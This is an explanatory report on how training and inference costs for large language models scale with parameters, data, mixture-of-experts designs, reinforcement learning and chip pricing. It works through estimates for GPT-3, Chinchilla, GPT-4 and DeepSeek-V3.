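# The Cost of Scaling Language Models Tenfold, Covering Many Domains, and Running Them in Real Time

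## What the cost question asks

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. It is a neural network, a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable numbers in them. Developers train it by tuning those numbers, instead of writing rules by hand, until the network predicts well what comes next in an enormous body of writing. Training takes a great many specialized chips, and answering people's requests takes more for as long as anyone uses the model. The cost question is how quickly spending on training and on answering requests grows when the model gets bigger and when people want it to be good at more things.

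The question took its present form in May 2020, when OpenAI presented GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described a network with 175 billion adjustable numbers, ten times as many as any earlier network of its type. Two years before, a leading model had about 100 million. *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* (Li) estimated that training GPT-3 would cost $4.6 million at the cheapest cloud prices of the day. That is an outsider's estimate of the cost of renting the chips, and OpenAI may have paid a quite different amount.

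*Hardware for Transformative AI*, a 2021 forum post, estimates that training a model 100 times the size of GPT-3, with about 17 trillion parameters, would cost billions of dollars. A commenter added that a really capable system might also take notes, hand jobs to sub-routines, and review and edit its drafts, and so use 10 or even 100 times more computation for each word. In *The Billion Dollar AI Problem That Just Keeps Scaling*, the trade publication The Next Platform called the economics of ever-larger general-purpose models "incredibly prohibitive". *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) raises a more guarded concern that training costs, and perhaps running costs too, could rule out the reliability and generality that real use requires.

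Together, these pieces form one argument. GPT-3 was costly, a model ten or a hundred times larger would cost far more, and a system competent in many fields might need many such models running side by side, so the total cost would be unaffordable. None of these writers makes the whole argument, and some of their contemporaries rejected it outright. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a post from July 2020, compared GPT-3's cost with the annual research and capital budgets of Google, Amazon and Microsoft and argued that another hundredfold increase was entirely plausible.

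### Parameters, tokens and operations

The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Developers typically store each one in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a billion parameters take up 2 gigabytes, according to *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks*. At that rate, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes. Parameter counts have kept growing since. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company released the model in October 2026.

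A token is a small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes. In English, a token is about two-thirds of a word. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 200 billion words.

Computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3's training compute as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is easy to confuse with FLOP. Li estimated that training GPT-3 on a single chip would take 355 years. Dividing the training compute by the number of seconds in 355 years gives about 28 trillion FLOP/s, the chip speed Li assumed.

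### How developers train a model and how people use it

Training begins with pretraining. The network reads a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely. This repeats across all the data. No one has to label anything, because the text already contains the correct tokens.

Post-training then adapts the pretrained model to particular tasks and trains it to behave well. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score determines how its parameters change. GPT-3's developers deliberately skipped task-specific training, so the $4.6 million covers only pretraining. An estimate for a present-day model must also include post-training. The International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that improvements increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's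 *AI Safety Report 2026*.

Inference is running the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to produce outputs. The model takes in a request, computes one new token, adds it to the text, and runs again to compute the next. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of these passes through the network.

### Dense networks and mixtures of experts

GPT-3 is a dense network, which means it uses all 175 billion parameters to process every token. Adding parameters to a dense network always adds computation. In a mixture of experts, computation depends much less on size. This design replaces some of the network's layers with parallel sub-networks, called experts, and adds a small router that picks only a few experts to process each token.

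Mixtral 8x7B, an earlier Mistral model, has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for any given token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it at 47 billion parameters in total, of which 13 billion are active, meaning they are used to process a given token. If *s* is the number of parameters that every token passes through and *e* is the size of one expert across all layers, then *s* + 8*e* = 47 and *s* + 2*e* = 13, in billions. Each expert therefore has about 5.7 billion parameters and the shared part about 1.7 billion. Adding eight more experts would nearly double the total and leave the arithmetic per token almost unchanged. The memory needed to hold the parameters would also nearly double, because the router may choose any expert for any token and the chips must hold all of them.

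Developers now often build models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A.X K2, a model from a South Korean government programme, has 688 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active. Its router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and one further expert handles every token. Its predecessor had 192 selectable experts and, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the same 33 billion active parameters. A.X K2 is almost four times larger than GPT-3 but does roughly a fifth of the arithmetic per token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar division into shared and selectable experts.

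Google's GLaM, a mixture-of-experts model, had seven times as many parameters as GPT-3, but *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that training it used 2.8 times less energy. GLaM also trained on newer chips, so its design accounts for only part of the saving.

### Three meanings of "ten times larger"

"A model ten times larger" can mean one that has ten times the parameters, uses ten times the training compute, or costs ten times as much. An estimate for one of these can be badly wrong for another.

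Chinchilla is a dense model with 70 billion parameters, less than half as many as GPT-3. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports training it on 1.4 trillion tokens, against GPT-3's 300 billion. Because it was trained on so much more text, Chinchilla took about 1.8 times as much training compute as GPT-3, at 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP. Estimating cost from parameter count would therefore wrongly make GPT-3 the more expensive of the two to train.

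The same training compute costs less over time because chips deliver more arithmetic per dollar each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* treats dollars and computation as separate measures because dollars show what a developer is willing and able to spend, while the amount of computation they buy keeps changing. A tenfold increase in training compute spread over several years can therefore cost well under ten times as much.

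The ambiguity predates the argument about cost. Brown and colleagues sorted earlier research into work that increased parameters and computation together, work that used mixtures of experts to increase parameters alone, and work that increased computation alone by passing data through the same parameters repeatedly. GPT-3 increased both, and most of the alarming projections of 2020 and 2021 were based on the assumption that its successors would too.

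### Paying once and paying per use

A developer pays for a training run once. Inference costs something for every token, without end. If *F* is the cost of training, *c* the cost of producing one token and *T* the number of tokens that the model produces over its lifetime, then

total cost = *F* + *c* × *T*, and average cost per token = *F*/*T* + *c*.

*F*/*T* approaches zero as use grows. Brown and colleagues defended GPT-3 on these grounds, saying that training consumed a lot of energy but the finished model could write 100 pages for about 0.4 kilowatt-hours. Heavier use does not reduce *c*, however. *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, a 2021 post, objects that people who call inference cheap are considering only a single step, and cites a 2018 OpenAI report that already attributed most of deep learning's computation to inference.

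Making a dense model ten times larger raises both *F*, which is paid once, and *c*, which is paid on every token. The effect of covering more subjects is harder to place in the formula because it depends on how the networks are arranged. The developer pays a separate *F* for each subject if each needs its own network, but only one *F* if a single network covers them all. If several networks must work on the same request at the same time, their *c*'s add up.

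### The argument in four premises

The claim that broad, fast, very large models are unaffordable rests on four premises, each open to its own test.

1. **A tenfold step multiplies cost steeply.** The test is to count the operations that a larger model needs, price the chips and the research that surround the training run, and project those prices forward.
2. **Each added domain adds a comparable cost.** A domain is a body of data or tasks, such as a language, images, law or robot control, on which one can measure performance separately. The test is what happens when developers train one model on many subjects, and what they pay to add a skill after pretraining.
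3. **Running several large networks at once is expensive**, above all when the answers must come quickly. The test is the price and delay of inference on real chips.
4. **The total exceeds what anyone will pay.** The test is to set the whole bill against developers' budgets and revenue.

The premise about domains looked more natural in 2020 than it does now. A commenter on the overhang post described DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as expecting to rebuild the brain module by module, with each module extremely large and expensive by the standards of the time. GPT-3 was already evidence against that picture, because one set of parameters could translate, answer questions and do simple sums, given only an instruction or a few examples in the request. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) noted that such a model might save energy because it needs no retraining for each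 new task. But the evidence was limited, since those tasks all used text, GPT-3 did little better than chance on some of them, and Brown and colleagues conceded that it had no grounding in video or physical interaction.

Brown and colleagues also gave the premise about running costs some early support, calling models of GPT-3's size "expensive and inconvenient" to run. The 2021 post on inference cost overstated the premise, claiming that GPT-3 needed hundreds of graphics chips just to fit in memory, when its 350 gigabytes fit on nine chips of 40 gigabytes each. Hardware has improved a lot since then. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them can hold it. The model would not fit at 16 bits per parameter, so its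 parameters must be stored at lower precision, and holding a model in memory is easier than getting fast answers from it. The premise is strongest when a model must answer quickly. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* raises the extreme case, in which every robot working in real time needs 10,000 high-end chips.

Even if the first three premises all held, they would show only that such a system is expensive. Whether the expense is prohibitive depends on who is paying and what they expect to earn. A sum that no university could find may be a small part of a large company's budget, and a company will spend more if it expects to earn more. Bryan Catanzaro, a research head at the chipmaker Nvidia, told The Next Platform in 2021 that one model might bring in several times what it cost to train. He added in *Pushing Forward the Frontiers of Natural Language Processing*, on Nvidia's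 blog, that people would have to be able to use so costly a model "in a lot of different contexts". On that view, breadth, which is counted as a cost in the argument, also brings in the revenue that pays for the training.

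## How much more computation a tenfold increase takes

Two quantities fix nearly all the arithmetic in a training run: the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of training tokens, *D*. The rule that joins them to the training compute *C*, in FLOP, is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*.

Estimators rarely disagree about the constant 6. When their estimates for a larger model differ by a factor of a thousand, as they do below, it is almost always because they assumed different amounts of data.

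### Six operations per parameter per token

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived the rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by counting arithmetic operations. Nearly all of a network's computation is multiplying incoming numbers by parameters and adding up the products. Each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes about 2*N* FLOP per token for a network with *N* parameters.

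Training also needs a backward pass, in which the program works out how to adjust the parameters. For each parameter, it computes how the error would change if the parameter changed and how the error would change if the incoming number changed. The preceding layer needs the second result for its own adjustments. Each calculation takes about as much work as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4*N* and the two passes together take 6*N*.

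Brown and colleagues used the rule to calculate GPT-3's training compute, multiplying 6 by 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens to get 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, so that figure cannot confirm the rule. Gopher, a dense DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, is a better test. It also trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 5.04 × 10²³ FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reports DeepMind's own count as 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule's estimate is an eighth lower, which hardly matters here.

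Among other things, the rule leaves out attention, the step in which the network compares each token with the others in its context. By Kaplan's formula, attention increases the computation in the forward pass by a fraction *n*/(12*d*), where *n* is the number of tokens in the context and *d* is the width of the network. Chinchilla had a width of 8,192 and a context of 2,048 tokens, so attention added about 2%. With a context of 98,000 tokens, it would have doubled the computation. An estimate for training on very long documents therefore needs to include attention, unless the model uses a form of it that takes less computation.

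The rule holds for wider networks. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and each connection is a parameter. Doubling the width therefore quadruples both the parameters and the arithmetic, so the amount of arithmetic per parameter stays the same.

### How much data a larger model needs

The rule does not fix *D*. To find the best value, Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next token, so a lower loss means better prediction. With ample data, each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. They found that the model size with the lowest loss at each level of compute grew as *C*^0.73, which leaves data growing as *C*^0.27. By this law, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.4 times as large and train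 it on only 1.9 times as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". Over the next two years, developers trained many large models on roughly 300 billion tokens, whatever the models' size.

In their 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues warned that if data grow that slowly, the loss their own law predicts from compute eventually drops below the lowest loss that so little data could allow. The two curves cross at about a trillion parameters and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than three times GPT-3's compute, though they thought the crossing point might be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

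In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated Kaplan's analysis with more than 400 models, most of them larger than Kaplan's. They estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways: from the lowest points of many training curves, from groups of models with equal compute, and from a formula fitted to all the final losses. These methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and data should grow at about the same rate as compute increases.

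Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result with Chinchilla, which used the same amount of training compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on more than four times the text. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. This is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, but weaker evidence for the exact exponent, because they had only those two comparable runs at large scale and saw signs that their law might still overstate the best model size for very large compute budgets.

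Hoffmann's team blamed the disagreement between the two laws on the learning-rate schedule, the plan by which a training program makes its adjustments smaller as it goes. Kaplan's team had used one schedule length for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a different cause. Kaplan's team had not counted the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into numbers. That table is negligible in a model of 175 billion parameters, but it can be half the total in a model of about 20 million, and many of Kaplan's models were smaller still. Pearce and Song trained five models of under 5 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left the embeddings out.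 Changing the schedule moved the exponent by only 0.03, and in the wrong direction to explain the disagreement. Five models that small would be weak evidence alone, but a simulation based on Chinchilla's formula gave the same answer.

Chinchilla's formula had a fault too. It has the form

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *L* is the loss, *E* is the part that no model can remove because language is partly unpredictable, and the other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. The published constants did not fit. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had then rounded the results. The published constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter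 at Chinchilla's scale, although Chinchilla itself had 20. The corrected fit is

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658,

and it implies about 20, in agreement with DeepMind's other two methods. The slip matters for cost, since an estimator who used the published constants would overstate the compute for a model of Chinchilla's size three and a half times.

More recent work supports the general picture but casts doubt on the ratio. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, showed that the formula is inaccurate when a model is very large or very small for its data, because the formula adds the two penalties as if they were independent when in fact they interact. They raised the sum of the penalties to a power, *k*, which they fitted along with the other constants. On their own training runs, this reduced the average error in predicting runs larger than any in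 the fit from 5.2% to 0.7%. On another team's runs, it reduced that error only from 2.5% to 2.3%. The two formulas give increasingly different ratios of tokens to parameters as budgets grow. At the scale of the largest current runs, the ratios differ a hundredfold, which means a tenfold difference in model size for the same budget. Twenty tokens per parameter is therefore a sound rule near Chinchilla's scale but an uncertain one far above it.

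### A model a hundred times the size of GPT-3

The 2021 forum estimate was for a model with about 17 trillion parameters, a hundred times as many as GPT-3. The table shows the larger model's training compute as a multiple of GPT-3's, under five assumptions about the data.

| Training data | 10 times the parameters | 100 times the parameters | Tokens for the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 300 billion tokens | 10 | 100 | 0.3 trillion |
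| Growing as *C*^0.27 (the 2020 law) | 23 | 550 | 1.6 trillion |
| The forum rule | 27 | 727 | 2.2 trillion |
| Growing in proportion to parameters | 100 | 10,000 | 30 trillion |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 1,170 | 117,000 | 350 trillion |

If the training data stay the same, compute (*C*) grows in proportion to the number of parameters (*N*), so a hundredfold increase in *N* takes 100 times the compute. Under the 2020 law, *N* grows as *C*^0.73, so *C* grows as *N*^1.37, and the same increase takes about 550 times the compute. If the data grow in proportion to *N*, both rise a hundredfold and compute rises 10,000-fold.

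The forum writer based the figure on a remembered rule that making GPT-3 five times larger would cost ten times as much, but could not find the rule's source again. A hundredfold increase in size takes 2.86 fivefold steps, which multiplies the cost by 10^2.86, or 727. That gives $8.7 billion if GPT-3 cost about $12 million, as the writer assumed, or $3.3 billion using Li's estimate of $4.6 million. The rule probably came from Kaplan and colleagues, who noted beside a chart that the best model size grows fivefold for each tenfold increase in compute. A reader wondered whether the second fivefold step might multiply the cost by more than the first. Under a power law it does not, because the ratio is the same at every scale.

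The forum estimate was therefore reasonable given the best evidence at the time, but it assumed a model with too many parameters for its training data. A network of 17 trillion parameters trained on 2.2 trillion tokens would have had about one token for every eight parameters. According to the corrected Chinchilla fit, a developer with the same compute would do better to train a model of about 1.4 trillion parameters on 28 trillion tokens. If the fit holds at that scale, the part of the loss that training can remove would be nearly 30% lower. A dense model of that size would also take about a thirteenth of the computation per token to run.

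The last two rows differ because GPT-3 was trained on too little data for its size, at 1.7 tokens per parameter. Increasing parameters and tokens by the same factor leaves that ratio unchanged, so to correct the shortage the developer must also raise the ratio almost twelvefold. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that training a 10-trillion-parameter model on enough data for its size would take 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 41,000 times GPT-3's compute.

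### What ten times the computation buys

Developers usually set a budget first and then choose the model's size. If parameters and data grow in the same proportion, ten times the compute allows about 3.2 (√10) times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens.

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the corrected fit gives a penalty of 0.082 for limited size and 0.075 for limited data. These add up to a reducible loss of 0.157, on top of the 1.817 that no amount of training removes. Increasing both parameters and tokens 3.2 times lowers the penalties to 0.055 and 0.049, and the reducible loss to 0.104, a cut of 34%. The original fit's constants give 30%, so the cut is roughly a third.

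Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, so the same proportional gain takes more compute each time. Halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute under the corrected fit and nearly 90 times under the original one.

The total loss falls much less, from 1.974 to 1.921, which is too small a drop to justify the larger run by itself. Ten times the compute raises the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct token from 13.9% to 14.6%.

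Yet a small change in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do. The same fit predicts losses of about 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a gap of little more than 1%, but Chinchilla got nearly a fifth fewer exam questions wrong. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are either easy for any model or impossible for any model to guess. The few that depend on knowing a fact or following an argument barely affect the average, but they determine the exam score. The gain was uneven, with Chinchilla doing better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

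Kaplan and colleagues foresaw this difficulty and compared loss to economic growth, which does not show the particular inventions behind it. A developer can use a scaling law to estimate how much ten times the compute will improve the average prediction. Customers pay for a model that can do a given job, however, and the scaling law does not predict whether the new model will be able to do it.

### Mixtures of experts

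For a mixture-of-experts model, *N* in the rule is the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Six times the active parameters times the tokens gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters instead would overestimate the computation by a factor of 31.

A model with 13 billion active parameters and 387 billion idle ones predicts better than a dense model with 13 billion, so its compute should be compared with that of a dense model that predicts equally well. To make this comparison, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group. They then trained a mixture of 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model of 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The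 mixture performed slightly better, using about a seventh of the compute.

This saving reduces the relative increase in computation for the next tenfold step only if it grows with scale. A constant sevenfold saving would lower the computation needed at every scale by the same factor, leaving the ratio between steps unchanged. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes when adding experts mainly has this kind of effect. Early work available in 2022 suggested that the advantage shrank in larger models. Hoffmann's team suspected that this was an artefact of holding the number of training tokens fixed. Tian and colleagues matched the amount of data to the available compute and found that the advantage grew with compute. Their largest models had 28 billion parameters, so applying this trend to leading models is an extrapolation.

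Mixture-of-experts models also follow the equal-growth rule. Tian and colleagues found that the best size grows as *C*^0.51 and the best amount of data as *C*^0.49. At any budget, however, the best mixture uses less computation per token than the best dense model and trains on more text, about 1.8 times as much at 10²² FLOP by their formulas.

Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, found that a developer who counts only FLOP should add idle parameters without limit. In their experiments at Amazon, predicted loss kept falling as the idle share rose, up to the highest share they had data for. Hardware sets a limit because idle experts take up memory, and chips do no useful arithmetic while they wait for tokens to move between experts. For a budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the best model under the FLOP-only law had 98.5% of its parameters idle, but four servers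 running for five days could not deliver that much useful arithmetic once the idle share passed 96%. When Sarkar and colleagues included hardware limits, the best model had a lower idle share and a lower predicted loss. Counting only operations therefore overstates the advantage of very sparse models, and part of the saving disappears when a developer pays for chip time.

### Small models with far more data than they need

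Training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that this ratio optimizes nothing else. A developer who expects heavy use also cares about the cost of each answer, which grows with the number of active parameters, so it is better to train a smaller model for much longer.

Some developers train small models on very large amounts of data. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. According to *UberWeb*, Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, or about 21,000 per parameter, using 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Like Chinchilla, it needed more training compute than GPT-3.

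According to the Chinchilla fit, the same compute would train a well-proportioned model of about 55 billion parameters, with a reducible loss of about 0.17, compared with 0.32 for the small model. But the small model takes about a thirtieth of the computation to produce each token. These figures are rough, because Videau and colleagues found the formula unreliable for lopsided cases such as a small model trained on an enormous amount of text.

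With this practice, a developer can use ten times the compute to train a model of the same size by giving it ten times the text. The compute needed to run the model stays the same per token.

### When the text runs short

All of these plans need training text. A well-proportioned dense model of 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, six times the 36 trillion used to train Qwen3. At 20 tokens per parameter, 36 trillion tokens are enough for a dense model of 1.8 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over a thousand times as much as GPT-3. A further tenfold increase in compute would require 114 trillion tokens.

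If the developer cannot find the extra text and puts all the extra compute into parameters, the first tenfold step after the text runs out still cuts the reducible loss by about 30% under the corrected fit, compared with 34% if the text had been available. The reduction then shrinks gradually, to 19% for the second step and 10% for the third, because the penalty for limited data stays the same. Each step also makes a dense model ten times as expensive to run, which may stop the developer before the shrinking improvements do.

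Better text can replace more text to some extent. Besiroglu and colleagues mention that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek found that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the data are better.

Another option is to repeat the text. The rule *C* ≈ 6*ND* still applies, with *D* as the number of tokens the model processes, so a second pass takes as much compute as the first. The model presumably learns less from it, but these laws don't show how much less, because Hoffmann's team trained on less than one pass through their data and Sarkar's team used a single pass. An estimate that counts repeated tokens as new ones will give the correct compute but too low a loss.

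A developer can also use a model to generate new training text. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or 2*N* FLOP for a model with *N* parameters, and training on it takes the usual 6*N*. If the two models are the same size, synthetic text adds a third to the compute per token. If the generating model is ten times larger, each token takes 20*N* to generate and 6*N* to train on, where *N* is the size of the model being trained, so the total is more than four times that of training on web text. Discarding poor samples raises the total further. The developer can spread the generation compute over several models by training them on the same text.

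### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data by attempting tasks, which takes computation beyond the usual 6*N* FLOP per token for updating the parameters. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds 2*N* for generating each token and another 2*N* for running it through a reference copy of the model, which is used to keep the new version from drifting too far. The total is 10*N* FLOP per token, or 8*N* without the reference copy.

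Reinforcement learning therefore takes about one and two-thirds times as many operations per token as pretraining. A reinforcement learning stage that processes a tenth as many tokens as pretraining adds about a sixth to the total. The discussion of adding skills covers how much reinforcement learning developers use and what they gain from it.

In reinforcement learning, inference takes most of the time but usually not most of the operations. For a model of 4 billion parameters, *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) estimates 0.35 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for generating attempts and 1.07 × 10¹⁸ for learning from them, so generation took about a quarter of the operations. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), where a model learned to carry out household tasks in a text simulation, generation took about 95% of the running time. Generation is slow because the model has to produce an attempt one token at a time,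 whereas an update can process all the tokens of a finished attempt together. Estimating chip time from the total operations and a chip's usual training speed will therefore give a figure that is much too low.

Generation can also take more operations than the update. The model learns nothing from some attempts, for example when every attempt at a task earns the same score, and a developer may drop these before the update. An update takes three times the operations of generating the same tokens, so generation takes more operations than the update once the model makes more than three attempts for each one it learns from.

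Using a larger model during training also adds computation. In one method, a strong teacher model scores every token that a smaller student generates. For each token, *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) counts 10 FLOP per student parameter and 2 per teacher parameter. If the teacher is ten times the student's size, running it takes two-thirds of the computation, even though only the student is being trained.

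## What a training run and the research behind it cost

A developer pays for chip time, so an estimator has to turn a count of FLOP into hours on a chip and then into money:

dollars = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

The peak is the fastest rate the chip's maker quotes. Utilization is the share of that peak that goes into useful model arithmetic. It never reaches 100%, because a chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Dividing by 3,600, the number of seconds in an hour, gives the result in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.

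*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, Epoch AI, 2026) uses this formula to estimate the cost of two Chinese companies' models. It assumes they were trained on Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. It also assumes utilization of 15% to 35% during pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

At 35% utilization, an H800 does about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP per hour. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 320 times as many as GPT-3's, therefore takes 80 million chip-hours and costs about $160 million at $2 an hour. The cost ranges from $120 million at the same utilization and the lowest price to $560 million at the lowest utilization and the highest price.

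Both extremes are unlikely, since each requires utilization and price to be at the ends of their ranges at the same time. Denain and Wu treat those ends as 10th and 90th percentiles. If utilization and price vary independently, the middle estimate for 10²⁶ FLOP is $260 million, with an 80% chance that the cost falls between $150 million and $450 million. These figures may still be too high for an American developer, because Denain and Wu lowered their usual utilization figure to account for the H800, which has the same peak speed as Nvidia's H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips.

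A run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs ten times as much as one of 10²⁶, provided the developer uses the same chips at the same utilization and price. That is $1.6 billion at 35% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, and $1.2 billion to $5.6 billion at the extremes. A cluster of 100,000 H800s at 35% utilization would finish the smaller run in 33 days and the larger one in 11 months. Finishing sooner takes more chips, but a bigger cluster has more links to keep busy and more parts that can fail, which can lower utilization. A drop from 35% to 30% would raise the bill by a sixth.

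The cost also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Denain and Wu use a peak of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, so a developer who trained in 8 bits at the same utilization would pay about $105 million for 10²⁶ FLOP instead of $160 million. Developers who announce a FLOP total rarely say how many bits each operation used.

Li's 2020 estimate for GPT-3 used the same calculation, at about $1.50 per chip-hour. An H800 costs $2 an hour and, at 35% utilization, does twelve times as much useful arithmetic in that time as the chip Li assumed. Training GPT-3 on H800s would therefore cost about $500,000.

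### Five prices for GPT-4

Estimates of what the same run cost differ most in the hourly price they use. That price depends on whether the developer rents or owns its chips, and on which hours the estimator charges to the model. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect by calculating costs in three ways.

Their preferred method counts amortized hardware plus energy. It starts with the price of the chips, the servers and the network connecting them, which is about twice the price of the chips alone. Hardware loses value as better hardware appears, by 28% a year in their model, and they charge the training run only for the value lost during the run. Suppose a chip and its share of the servers and network cost $30,000. By their formula, an hour of training on it costs about $1.10 when it is new, or 80 cents if the run starts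 a year after the purchase.

Energy adds a small amount to the hardware cost. Across the leading models that Cottier and colleagues examined, it averaged 9% of the combined total, compared with 44% for the chips, 29% for the rest of the servers and 17% for the network.

Their second method multiplies the same chip-hours by the price of renting the chips from a cloud company. This is much easier, because cloud companies publish their prices, and it gives results about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues expect it to overstate what leading developers pay, since most of them own their chips or have private rental deals.

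The third method covers the whole development of a model. It adds the cost of experiments, failed attempts, tests, later tuning and research staff pay. Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

| What the estimator counts for GPT-4 | Cost |
|---|---|
| Value the hardware lost in the final training run, plus energy | $40 million |
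| The final training run at cloud prices | about $80 million |
| Value the hardware lost over the whole development | $90 million |
| Whole development, with staff and energy | about $140–190 million |
| Buying all the hardware | $800 million |

The cloud figure assumes that renting the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost twice as much, as it did on average. The figure that includes staff is calculated from the finding that hardware made up 47% to 64% of total development cost for the four models. The other three figures are direct estimates. The bottom figure is twenty times the top one, though every row describes the same model.

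The right row depends on the purpose. A company that will use its chips for years needs an amortized figure, which counts only each model's share of the chips' value. A newcomer deciding whether it could enter the business would need the full $800 million up front to buy the chips, although it could rent them instead. Someone comparing two models needs the same method for both. Setting Li's $4.6 million for GPT-3 beside the $800 million for GPT-4 would suggest that costs rose more than 170-fold in three years, but Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of the whole development at $4 million for GPT-3 and $90 million for GPT-4, a 22-fold rise.

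Staff pay is the least certain component. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors listed for each model, 284 for GPT-4. They assumed that the typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on the model, and that typical pay was $330,000 a year including shares. By this method, staff pay came to 29% to 49% of development cost. The 49% is for Google's Gemini Ultra, which lists 941 contributors, and they suspect that it is too high. Google also does not sell the training chips it builds, so their price is an estimate between what they cost to make and what Nvidia would charge for similar chips. None of the three methods includes the cost of data-centre buildings or of acquiring training data.

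### What DeepSeek's six million dollars bought

The best-known training cost of recent years is probably that of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. In its technical report, DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800 chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Many readers compared that with the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars attributed to American models and concluded that DeepSeek had found a far cheaper way to train.

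DeepSeek-V3 was cheap to train because it needed few operations, which was a real achievement of design, but DeepSeek paid an ordinary price for each one. The model has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule *C* ≈ 6*ND* puts its pretraining at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 35% utilization of the 16-bit peak, that should take 2.64 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek reported 2.66 million for pretraining. (Much of the arithmetic was in 8 bits, and utilization was about 23% of the 8-bit peak.) At the same price per operation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $170 million.

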